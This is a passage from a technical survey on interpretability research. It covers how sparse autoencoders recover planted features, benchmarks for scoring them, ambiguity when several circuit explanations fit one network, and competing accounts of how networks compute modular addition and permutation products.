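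Methods that rank directions by variance can miss a feature that accounts for little of it. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. A plot of the first two components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy bit, and almost no trace of the parity. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still output the easy bit perfectly, but its accuracy on the parity was at chance until they kept at least four. Training the network on more easy features moved the parity into even later components.

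The easy bit seems to dominate partly because the network learns it earlier, and partly because the network spreads the parity over several intermediate patterns. When the network learned the parity first, the gap between the two features narrowed, but the easy bit still dominated. The researchers then counted all the variance explained by the 16 possible patterns of the four parity bits, because a network can compute parity through various intermediate steps. By this measure, the gap disappeared if the network had learned the parity first, but remained large if it had learned both features together.

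Rare features also explained less variance than common ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this is because common features receive more training updates, but part of the difference follows from how variance is calculated. A feature that adds a fixed direction to the activations with probability $p$ contributes variance in proportion to $p(1-p)$, so a feature present in 10% of inputs contributes 36% as much variance as an equally strong feature present in 50%.

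The bias towards easy features varied with architecture and training. It was larger in deeper MLPs, but reversed slightly in networks trained to convergence with moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) and Adam, a common training algorithm. An untrained network is also a useful control here, because the easy bit could be read from its last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. Finding that bit in a trained network's activations is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything.

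### More features than dimensions

The parity network had only two features. Principal components can't separate features in superposition because there are at most as many components as neurons.

The copying network $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx + b)$, in which Olah and colleagues studied interference weights, comes from the study of superposition by Elhage and colleagues. Each input $x_i$ is a planted feature. It is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The hidden activations are $h = Wx$, so column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training minimises

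$$\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

where $x'$ is the output and $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

When all five features are always present, a network with two hidden dimensions stores the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When the features are rare enough, it stores all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU keeps only the most important features, no matter how rare the features are.

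The pentagon shows both how superposition works and how it fails. Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is on, with a value of 1, then $W^\top Wx$ is

$$(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31)$$

The second and fifth entries are interference. Adding −0.31 to every output cancels them, and the ReLU sets the negative entries to zero. Only feature 1 remains, though its value has dropped to 0.69.

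But if features 1 and 3 are both on, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. The network then outputs 0.31 for feature 2, which is off, and zero for the two features that are on. Such errors matter little when features are rare, because few inputs have more than one feature on. If each feature is on 10% of the time, about 8% of inputs have two or more on. If each is on 1% of the time, only about 0.1% do.

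### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the feature directions from the activations alone, by learning to reproduce an activation vector $h$ in two steps:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The entries of $z$ are called latents, and there are usually many more of them than there are neurons in the layer. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a learned direction, and together these columns form the dictionary. The original training objective is to minimise

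$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term encourages accurate reconstruction, and the second encourages the SAE to use few latents by adding a penalty. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ must have a fixed length, usually 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty tiny by scaling the latents down and the columns up.

The objective does not include the true features, but the penalty can still lead the SAE to learn them. If $h$ has length 1 and the SAE reconstructs it exactly without using $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$, the latents must add up to at least 1. They add up to exactly 1 only if the direction of every active latent is the same as that of $h$. If many activations contain a single feature, the dictionary with the lowest penalty therefore includes that feature's direction.

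The penalty also makes the SAE miss weak features. Suppose a feature adds $a$ times its direction to the activations, and let $z$ be the matching latent's value. The SAE minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, so the best $z$ is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. The SAE thus misses features weaker than $\lambda/2$ and underestimates the rest by $\lambda/2$. Lampinen and colleagues add that the squared error in the reconstruction term favours features with high variance, so an SAE may also miss others that are just as important to the network.

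### Scoring the match

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so researchers have to match learned directions to planted ones before scoring them. They usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Let $d_1, \dots, d_N$ be the planted directions and $w_1, \dots, w_L$ the learned ones. Three scores are common:

- **Mean max cosine similarity** takes the best match for each planted direction and averages the results: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j \cos(d_i, w_j)$.
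- **The recovered fraction** is the share of planted directions whose best match exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8.
- **The mean correlation coefficient (MCC)** pairs each learned direction with a different planted one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages over the $\min(L, N)$ pairs.

Whether a feature counts as recovered can depend on the similarity threshold. If a learned direction lies halfway between two perpendicular planted ones, its cosine similarity to each is 0.71, so it recovers both at a threshold of 0.7 and neither at 0.8. Even 0.8 is lenient, since it allows directions up to 37 degrees apart to match. A latent that combines one planted feature with half of another, perpendicular one has a similarity of 0.89 to the first and passes.

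Chance matches are also more likely in low dimensions. In a plane, any direction is within 36 degrees of one of five evenly spaced directions, and the cosine of 36 degrees is 0.81. An untrained SAE with five evenly spaced directions would therefore recover 100% of any planted features at a threshold of 0.8. In 100 dimensions, by a rough calculation, the best match for a planted direction among 3,200 random ones has a similarity of only about 0.35, well below the threshold.

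None of these scores measures whether a latent is active at the right times. The survey by Shi and colleagues describes an experiment on 22 planted features that an SAE had matched with a similarity above 0.90. For two of them, the matching latent was inactive whenever the feature was present. In a deliberately degraded SAE, this happened for up to 17. Researchers can detect the problem by treating each latent as a yes-or-no detector of its feature and computing an F1 score.

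### Early success and merged features

In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture tested whether SAEs recover planted directions. They drew twice as many random directions as dimensions. For each example, they added up a few of these directions at random to produce the activations, rather than training a network to produce them. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

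The SAE recovered the planted directions almost completely, which surprised the researchers, who had thought it might reconstruct the activations well using the wrong directions. Recovery was good over nearly a tenfold range of penalties and with dictionaries up to eight times the size of the planted set, though larger dictionaries needed larger penalties. When the penalty was too small, the SAE reconstructed the activations well but recovered the features poorly, so low reconstruction error did not guarantee recovery even in this favourable case.

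Ordinary activations have no planted directions to help choose the settings, so the Conjecture researchers looked for other signs that a dictionary was correct. For example, they compared dictionaries from separate training runs, reasoning that runs that found the true features would agree, while unsuccessful runs could each go wrong in a different way. When they applied the method to a small language model, the results differed enough from those on the synthetic data that they couldn't tell whether the SAE had found the true features.

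Features that always occur together are a harder case. Suppose every input has one of two shapes and one of two colours, making four features. A network with two hidden dimensions can store the shapes in opposite directions along one axis and the colours in opposite directions along the other. Every activation then combines a shape and a colour. When researchers trained SAEs with four latents on such activations, most of the learned directions were diagonal, each representing a combination such as "green circle".

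The penalty explains this result. If a shape and a colour both have strength 1, separate latents for them add up to 2, while a single latent for the combination needs only $\sqrt 2$, or 1.41. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so the SAE learns the combination, which has the lower penalty. All four planted features then have a best match of 0.71.

When the strengths always match, the diagonals are arguably the right answer, because only the four combinations occur. But the SAEs learned diagonals even more cleanly when the two strengths $a$ and $b$ were independent random numbers between 0 and 1. In that case, the activations of separate latents sum to $a + b$, which averages 1, while those of diagonal latents sum to $\sqrt2\,\max(a, b)$, which averages 0.94. The penalty is therefore still lower for the diagonals, but only by about 6%.

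A diagonal dictionary needs two latents to reconstruct an activation that contains only one feature. So, by the same calculation, separate latents score better on the training objective once more than about 22% of the activations contain only one feature. When 75% did, SAEs found the planted features more often, but still not reliably. Some of the remaining failures must have come from training that didn't reach the best solution, since separate latents now scored better.

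### Harder tests in 2026

The 2022 test had only two planted features per dimension. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes recovery too easy, since researchers often use SAEs with 32 or more latents per dimension in practice. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active in each example. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its size and sparsity matched the data.

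The four designs tested differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for every example. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some examples can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when its value is below that threshold. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries in which the first few latents must give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves.

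When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them at a threshold of 0.8. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200) but still explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about 6% of examples and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

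In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with more of the structure they expect in language models. It has 16,384 planted feature directions in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. Most features belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, much as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent cannot be active together, and the whole set also has weaker correlations.

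The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of planted features, because SAEs for language models are probably also too small to cover every feature. MCC averages over the number of latents or the number of features, whichever is smaller, so an SAE of this size could score a perfect 1 while missing 12,288 of the 16,384 planted features. The percentages from the two 2026 tests therefore can't be compared directly, as Shi and colleagues also point out.

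No SAE design recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka did best overall, with an F1 score of about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to detect each of the 4,096 most common features, and the probes' F1 scores averaged 0.974. The probes had an unfair advantage because their training data included labels for when each feature was active. But their high scores show that the information was easy to read from the activations, so missing information did not cause the SAEs' errors.

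When more latents were allowed to be active, the SAEs missed fewer features but produced more false positives. The researchers regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement because it builds in the main assumption behind SAEs, that each feature is a direction. A design that fails here is therefore unlikely to work on a real language model.

### How reconstruction can succeed without recovery

In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, one reason is that a few features account for most of the variance. The logarithms of the feature frequencies were spread evenly between $10^{-5.5}$ and $10^{-1.2}$. A feature's contribution to the variance is roughly proportional to its frequency, so the most common fraction $q$ of the features contributes about

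$$1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

For $q = 0.08$ this is 55%, so an SAE that recovered only the most common 8% of the features could explain more than half of the variance. It could reach 71% with only a rough approximation of the rest.

Unequal frequencies can't explain the case in which all the features were equally common. There, the sheer number of directions probably matters more. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, some of them will point roughly towards any given activation, whether or not they match planted features. Suppose the dictionary is completely random, and we repeatedly pick the direction closest to whatever part of the activation remains unexplained. The best match has a similarity of about 0.35, so each step removes about 12% of the remaining squared length. After 20 steps, only about

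$$0.88^{20} \approx 0.08$$

is left. A random dictionary could thus explain roughly 90% of the variance without recovering a single feature, provided that something chose the directions this carefully. An ordinary SAE chooses all its latents in one step, so it does worse.

The Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time. On SynthSAEBench, it explained the most variance of the five designs tested but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, which increases the overlap between them, the SAE explained even more variance but recovered the features less well. They conclude that it uses accidental overlaps between planted directions to improve the reconstruction.

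Similar results appear on activations from a language model, where the true features are unknown. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE whose learned directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values. This constrained SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normally trained SAE. Its latents were almost as easy to describe in words, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90.

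Even an SAE whose dictionary has all the right directions must still identify which features are active. This is hard because, in this test, the 20 active features overlap slightly with each of the 3,180 inactive ones. If the SAE only measured the activation's component along every planted direction, about 50 inactive features would typically look at least as strong as an average active one. This may explain why TopK recovered far more features than the other designs in the realistic version without explaining any more variance.

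### Checking the benchmarks against planted features

Nobody can compute a recovery score for an SAE trained on a language model, so researchers compare these SAEs using indirect scores, many of which are collected in the SAEBench benchmark. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used the planted features of SynthSAEBench to check three of these scores. A score that measures quality should rank SAEs in roughly the same order as ranking them by true recovery.

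Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a concept from a few latents and measures its accuracy. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading cue, switches off the latents most associated with that cue, and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents that matter most for detecting one class and measures whether detection of that class worsens more than detection of related classes.

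Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs and computed the rank correlation between each score and MCC. The sparse probing results in the table are for detecting single features that the SAE was large enough to cover. The number of latents is how many the classifier used (1, 4 or 16) or how many were switched off (10, 100 or 500).

| Score | Fewest latents | Intermediate | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
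| Sparse probing | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked recovery fairly well, but it could not separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. Probes using 16 latents had accuracy above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Targeted probe perturbation scores were unrelated to recovery at the standard setting of 10 latents. Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable at that setting, but Chanin also scored an artificial "oracle" built from the exact directions and strengths of 4,096 planted features. The oracle ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though its recovery is perfect by construction. When Chanin switched off 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get lower scores.

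With 500 latents switched off, both perturbation scores for SAEs trained on a language model fell as training went on, which would imply that an SAE gets worse as it learns. This is further reason to doubt the scores, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using them. Other scores in SAEBench rely on the meaning of text or on editing a language model's answers, so they can't be checked on synthetic activations.

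### What synthetic activations leave out

In the 2022 test by Sharkey and colleagues and in both 2026 recovery tests, a formula generated the activations. This guarantees that the planted directions are present and removes any difference between the data ground truth and the model ground truth. But because no trained network produced the activations, these tests don't show how an SAE performs when a network ignores a planted feature, merges it with another or computes it through intermediate steps.

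Researchers also can't use synthetic activations to test whether a recovered direction affects behaviour, because these activations don't lead to an output. Lampinen and colleagues could shift their network's activations along a direction and see whether its answer changed. With synthetic activations, a researcher can only compare directions and check when the latents are active.

Another missing control is an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the latents were about as easy to describe as those from trained models, possibly because the text already has a sparse structure that random weights largely preserve. The latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few words,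 and unlike those from trained networks, they didn't become more complex in later layers. An SAE can therefore correctly recover structure that comes from the data and not from anything the network learned.

Board games offer a compromise, because the network is trained and the rules define many of the properties it should represent. Shi and colleagues describe a study of networks trained on lists of chess moves. The best SAEs scored 0.48 on how well single latents detected properties of the board, compared with 0.11 for SAEs trained on a random network and 0.98 for probes. The trained network clearly represented the board, and the SAEs recovered part of that representation. But probes found little information about the board in an early layer, and that layer scored 0.52 on a related test of reconstructing the position. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their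 starting squares, which are easy to guess.

Using a small MLP trained on planted data would bring the network back into the test, but it would be harder to specify which directions an SAE should recover. Take the earlier example with activations $3e\,u + h\,v$, and suppose an SAE has four latents. If it used one latent for each value of each feature, the active latents would add up to 4. If it used one for each combination of $e$ and $h$, the single active latent would be only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16, so the penalty favours the combinations. Their similarity is 0.95 to the easy direction and 0.32 to the hard one. At a threshold of 0.8, the SAE would have recovered one feature out of two, even though its active latent always determines the values of both.

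## When several explanations fit the same network

The designer of a planted dataset chooses the rule behind the labels, but not the steps by which a network computes it. XOR, for instance, is 1 when exactly one of two bits, A and B, is 1. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", two formulas for it are:

- **"Not both":** $(A \vee B) \wedge \neg(A \wedge B)$
- **"One alone":** $(A \wedge \neg B) \vee (B \wedge \neg A)$

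They agree on every input but have different intermediate steps:

| A, B | A ∨ B | A ∧ B | A ∧ ¬B | B ∧ ¬A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two hidden neurons are enough to compute XOR with either formula. A "not both" network can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1)$, and a "one alone" network can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B) + \mathrm{ReLU}(B-A)$. Both give the correct output for every pair of binary inputs. But no neuron in the "not both" network activates only when A is present without B, so a researcher who expected such a neuron because of the labelling rule would wrongly penalize a method for not reporting it. Bilinear networks that solve XOR perfectly can also have different eigenvectors from one another.

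In this example, each network has its own explanation. A harder problem arises when several explanations fit the same network. Identifiability means that only one explanation meets the stated criteria for a given network.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested identifiability on MLPs small enough for the researchers to enumerate the candidate explanations. They used two common strategies, each with its own criteria.

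In one strategy, the researcher first looks for a circuit within the network. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit, run without the rest of the network, gives a different answer from the full network. Even if this error is zero, the researcher still has to interpret the circuit by assigning a logic gate to each neuron. To do this, the researcher picks a cut-off for each neuron's activation, treats the values on either side as 0 and 1, and checks that the gates fit together.

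The other strategy starts with a formula and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. To test a proposed match, the researcher runs the network on a "source" input and records the neuron's activation. They then run the network on a "base" input with the neuron set to that activation, and in the formula they replace the matching intermediate value with its value on the source input. Interchange accuracy is the share of base–source pairs for which the network and the formula give the same output.

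Suppose someone claims that the first hidden neuron in each of the two XOR networks above holds A ∧ ¬B. Let the base be (0, 0) and the source (0, 1). A ∧ ¬B is 0 for the source, so the output should stay at 0. It does in the "one alone" network, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B)$ is 0 for the source. In the "not both" network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B)$ is 1 for the source, so the output rises to 1, which refutes the claim.

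Results were much less clear for trained networks. In a network trained to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 in total. They also tested two formulas and found 159 ways to align them with the neurons at perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each formula.

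A second network of the same size had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings. In one of these circuits, a neuron could be read in two ways because its activation was highest when both bits were off, lower when one was on and lowest when both were on. With a low cut-off it detected "not both", and with a higher one it detected "neither". Another neuron could be read in the same two ways. In half of the circuit's 24 readings, the first neuron meant "not both" and the other meant "neither", and in the other half the meanings were reversed.

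Interchange accuracy was more selective. Of 56 formulas for XOR, only four fitted the second network, with 12 alignments between them. These four disagree less than the count suggests. Two of them are

$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\big)$$

which are the same formula with some 0s and 1s swapped, and they match the same neurons. The remaining two add a redundant step. All four are therefore versions of "not both", and none has A ∧ ¬B as a step. But two different neurons could each play the part of A ∨ B, so the location was still ambiguous.

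As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. The search undercounted readings because it skipped the densest circuits and never assigned a gate to a group of neurons.

Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this because a network with more to compute has fewer neurons to spare. Adding noise to the training inputs had mixed effects. The average number of circuits fell from 52.3 to 28.6, but the number of readings per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400, and the number of alignments hardly changed. Training to a lower loss reduced the number of explanations only modestly.

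They also trained a larger MLP to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't list all its circuits, but they found 3,209 perfect ones in its last few layers, which had three neurons each.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have also disagreed about how networks do simple arithmetic. In modular addition, the answer is the remainder of $a+b$ after division by a fixed number $p$. A clock works this way with $p = 12$, so 5 hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Trained networks often place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/p$.

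Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two ways to get the answer from there. The clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates. The pizza algorithm averages the two points and works out the answer from the direction of their midpoint. The scores for a candidate answer $c$ are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

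The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other, this distance is zero and the algorithm fails. On a 12-hour dial, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several circles with different values of $w$.

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained with $p = 59$. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions and can multiply inputs. The other had constant attention, which makes it equivalent to a ReLU MLP. Three kinds of evidence suggested that the constant-attention network used the pizza algorithm:

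- **Gradients:** the pizza algorithm treats $a$ and $b$ symmetrically, so the output's gradients with respect to their positions should match. Their cosine similarity was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.
- **Dependence on $a-b$:** a measure that is low when the correct answer's score depends on $a-b$ was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.
- **Fit:** when the researchers kept only one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's outputs, and the clock formula explained 75%.

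Someone who had considered only the clock explanation might have accepted 75% as a reasonable fit. The pizza explanation was also incomplete. Zhong and colleagues had checked what the MLP layer did to the midpoint by running every input, but they had not explained how the layer did it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) later explained the layer as a form of numerical integration.

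Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They grouped neurons that use the same circle and studied each group's values before the ReLU. These values should form a circle if the network had already added the angles. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, including the supposed clock, the values formed a filled disc, as they would if the network had added the two points. Hundreds of newly trained networks also showed very similar patterns, whichever of the two kinds of attention they used.

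McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose one algorithm that covers all these networks. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the network, each circle similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network picks the number found in every set. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that implement the same search with different data structures.

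This account explains what the networks have in common, but a template broad enough to cover them all gives less detail about each one. The gradients that Zhong and colleagues measured still differ between the two networks, so the dispute is partly about how large a difference must be to count as a different algorithm.

### Two accounts of multiplying permutations

A similar dispute concerns one-hidden-layer MLPs that combine permutations. A permutation of five items is one of the 120 ways to reorder them. The network receives two permutations and has to output the result of applying one after the other.

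Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that such networks multiply matrices. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each permutation $a$ so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$, and it is irreducible if it can't be broken into smaller representations. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and picks the $c$ that maximizes the trace of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$. The maximum occurs at $c = ab$, where the product is the identity matrix.

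*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. It found that neurons respond to cosets, sets of permutations such as "all those that move the item in place 1 to place 5". Two permutations combine to do this if the first moves the item to some place and the second moves the item in that place to place 5. A neuron can detect this by adding two numbers, one from each permutation. One permutation gives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the place, and the other gives the opposite number for the same place. The sum is zero exactly when the places match.

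Most of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fits this account. For example, the network's outputs correlate with the trace, but the number of relevant cosets that $ab$ and $c$ share also correlates with it. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, except for a representation whose matrices are just the numbers 1 and −1. They also found that over 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, most of them by a factor of a million or more.

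The most distinctive evidence came from interventions. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so a single neuron can't distinguish a negative sum from a match. The coset account therefore predicts that replacing ReLU with the absolute value will improve performance. It also predicts that reversing the sign of both contributions won't hurt performance, but reversing only one will hurt it badly. The table gives averages over 128 networks.

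| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.00000197 |
| Both signs reversed | 100% | 0.00000197 |
| Only the left sign reversed | 0% | 22.39 |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 0.0000000000004 |

An improvement after someone replaces part of a trained network is surprising, and the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) re-examined both accounts and found structure that both had missed. The matrices of the irreducible representations matter, but they act by shuffling a small set of vectors that the network has learned. For permutations of four items, these vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron.

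To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof of accuracy. A program takes the weights and the explanation and calculates a minimum accuracy that the network is certain to reach. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the guarantee is still valid but weaker. For five items, running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a useful explanation has to produce a good guarantee faster. Theirs took a third of the time, but guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues couldn't obtain any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Their explanation is therefore better supported, though the test doesn't rule out another that would do equally well.

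### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network does and helps people control it. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

Explanations that agree on ordinary inputs can predict different results when someone intervenes on the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the input X, and the output is A ∨ B. A circuit containing only A has zero error, and so does one containing only B. If someone trusted the first circuit and switched off A to suppress the output, the output would not change, because B would still copy X.

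The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest doesn't help, but testing them with interventions does. When X is 0 and an experimenter forces A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both neurons remains. In larger networks, it is hard to know which interventions to try. The paper recommends that researchers who can't single out one explanation report all those that remain.

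*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that the ambiguity persists beyond tiny MLPs, in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. If each connection adds a little to the output, there are so many subsets of connections that some very different ones add up to nearly the same total. These subsets give the same answer whenever that answer leads by a large enough margin. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), evidence for circuits also does not hold up when researchers make different but reasonable analysis choices.

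Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of 12 selected neurons in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose first step gives "Simba" and whose final answer is "Scar". In 28 cases, replacing the activations of all 12 neurons with those from the first-step question made the model prefer the first step's answer. In 17 of these, replacing either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to produce the same preference. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

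### Which planted-data tests this affects

The ambiguity matters most for tests that grade an explanation of a network's internal steps. A circuit that differs from the one the designer expected may still meet every stated criterion. Setting the weights by hand doesn't solve this, because a hand-set network can also contain two routes to the same output. If parameter decomposition reports only one of two redundant mechanisms, its description is incomplete but still reproduces the output.

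Having several possible explanations is much less of a problem for tests that measure only whether the output depends on a planted input. For instance, the accuracy ceilings in the 8×8 example apply whatever circuits the network uses. Changing a pixel and measuring the output also gives a definite result once the researcher has specified the change.

The results of Méloux and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants to test circuits can reduce the ambiguity by training a small network on several rules at once. The designer can then enumerate the circuits that pass and accept any of them as correct. A method that returns one of two equivalent circuits would get full marks unless it claimed that the other played no part.

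## What results on planted data say about other networks

A failed test on planted data tells researchers more about a method than a passed one. Extending this to ordinary networks, whose features nobody knows, depends on two premises:

- **A correct key:** the answer key describes what the trained network does.
- **An easier problem:** whatever makes the planted problem hard for the method also makes ordinary problems hard.

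If a method fails on planted data because of a difficulty that also occurs in other networks, the failure is evidence that it could fail on them too. Passing the test doesn't support a similar conclusion, because ordinary networks may be hard to explain in ways the test leaves out.

Suppose half of all methods are reliable on ordinary networks, and that 95% of the reliable ones and 60% of the unreliable ones pass a test. A pass then raises the probability that a method is reliable from 50% to 61%, and a failure lowers it to 11%. If the test were harder, so that only 20% of the unreliable methods passed but 95% of the reliable ones still did, a pass would raise the probability to 83%. But if a wrong answer key or strange data meant that only 60% of the reliable methods passed the original test, neither a pass nor a failure would change the probability from 50%.

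### Failures that may not count

An answer key can be wrong even when the designers know exactly how they made the data. For example, the toy model with 50 neurons turned out not to compute 100 functions. Lee and colleagues argue that keys derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only for networks whose weights were set by hand, because many different models can fit the same data equally well. Their argument holds for keys that give each input an exact score, but it is too strict for a key that only lists which inputs a network depends on, since researchers can check that list in a trained network by changing each input and seeing whether the output changes.

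Unrealistic data can also make a good method fail. Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested dictionaries suit hierarchical data, recovered almost nothing when the planted features were equally common and unrelated. But they did better than the other designs on the more realistic SynthSAEBench, where most features belong to trees. The two tests also differed in other ways, such as dictionary size, so hierarchy may not fully explain the gap.

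### Passes that may not carry over

A method can pass a test because it shares the test's assumptions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who determine the correct answers by removing parts of the input, note that many attribution methods estimate importance the same way. A method that removed the same parts would get a perfect score by definition. A trivial method can also do well if the planted pattern is in a predictable place. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes this problem for graph classifiers, where listing the nearest nodes may score well.

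Developers may also adapt their methods to a familiar test. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for explanations of language models, includes two tasks because researchers had not studied them. It warns that repeated work on the same tasks can lead to improvements that apply only to a narrow range of data.

A small change in the training data can make a method fail a test it would otherwise pass. In one experiment, researchers trained MLPs to recognise 16 secret strings of bits and then tried to recover the strings from the networks. They used several search methods, most of which start from a guess and change bits to raise the network's output. One training scheme used half secrets and half random strings, while the other also included near misses that differed from a secret in a few bits. The table gives the number of secrets that the best method recovered from ReLU networks.

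| Hidden layers | Without near misses | With near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 2 |

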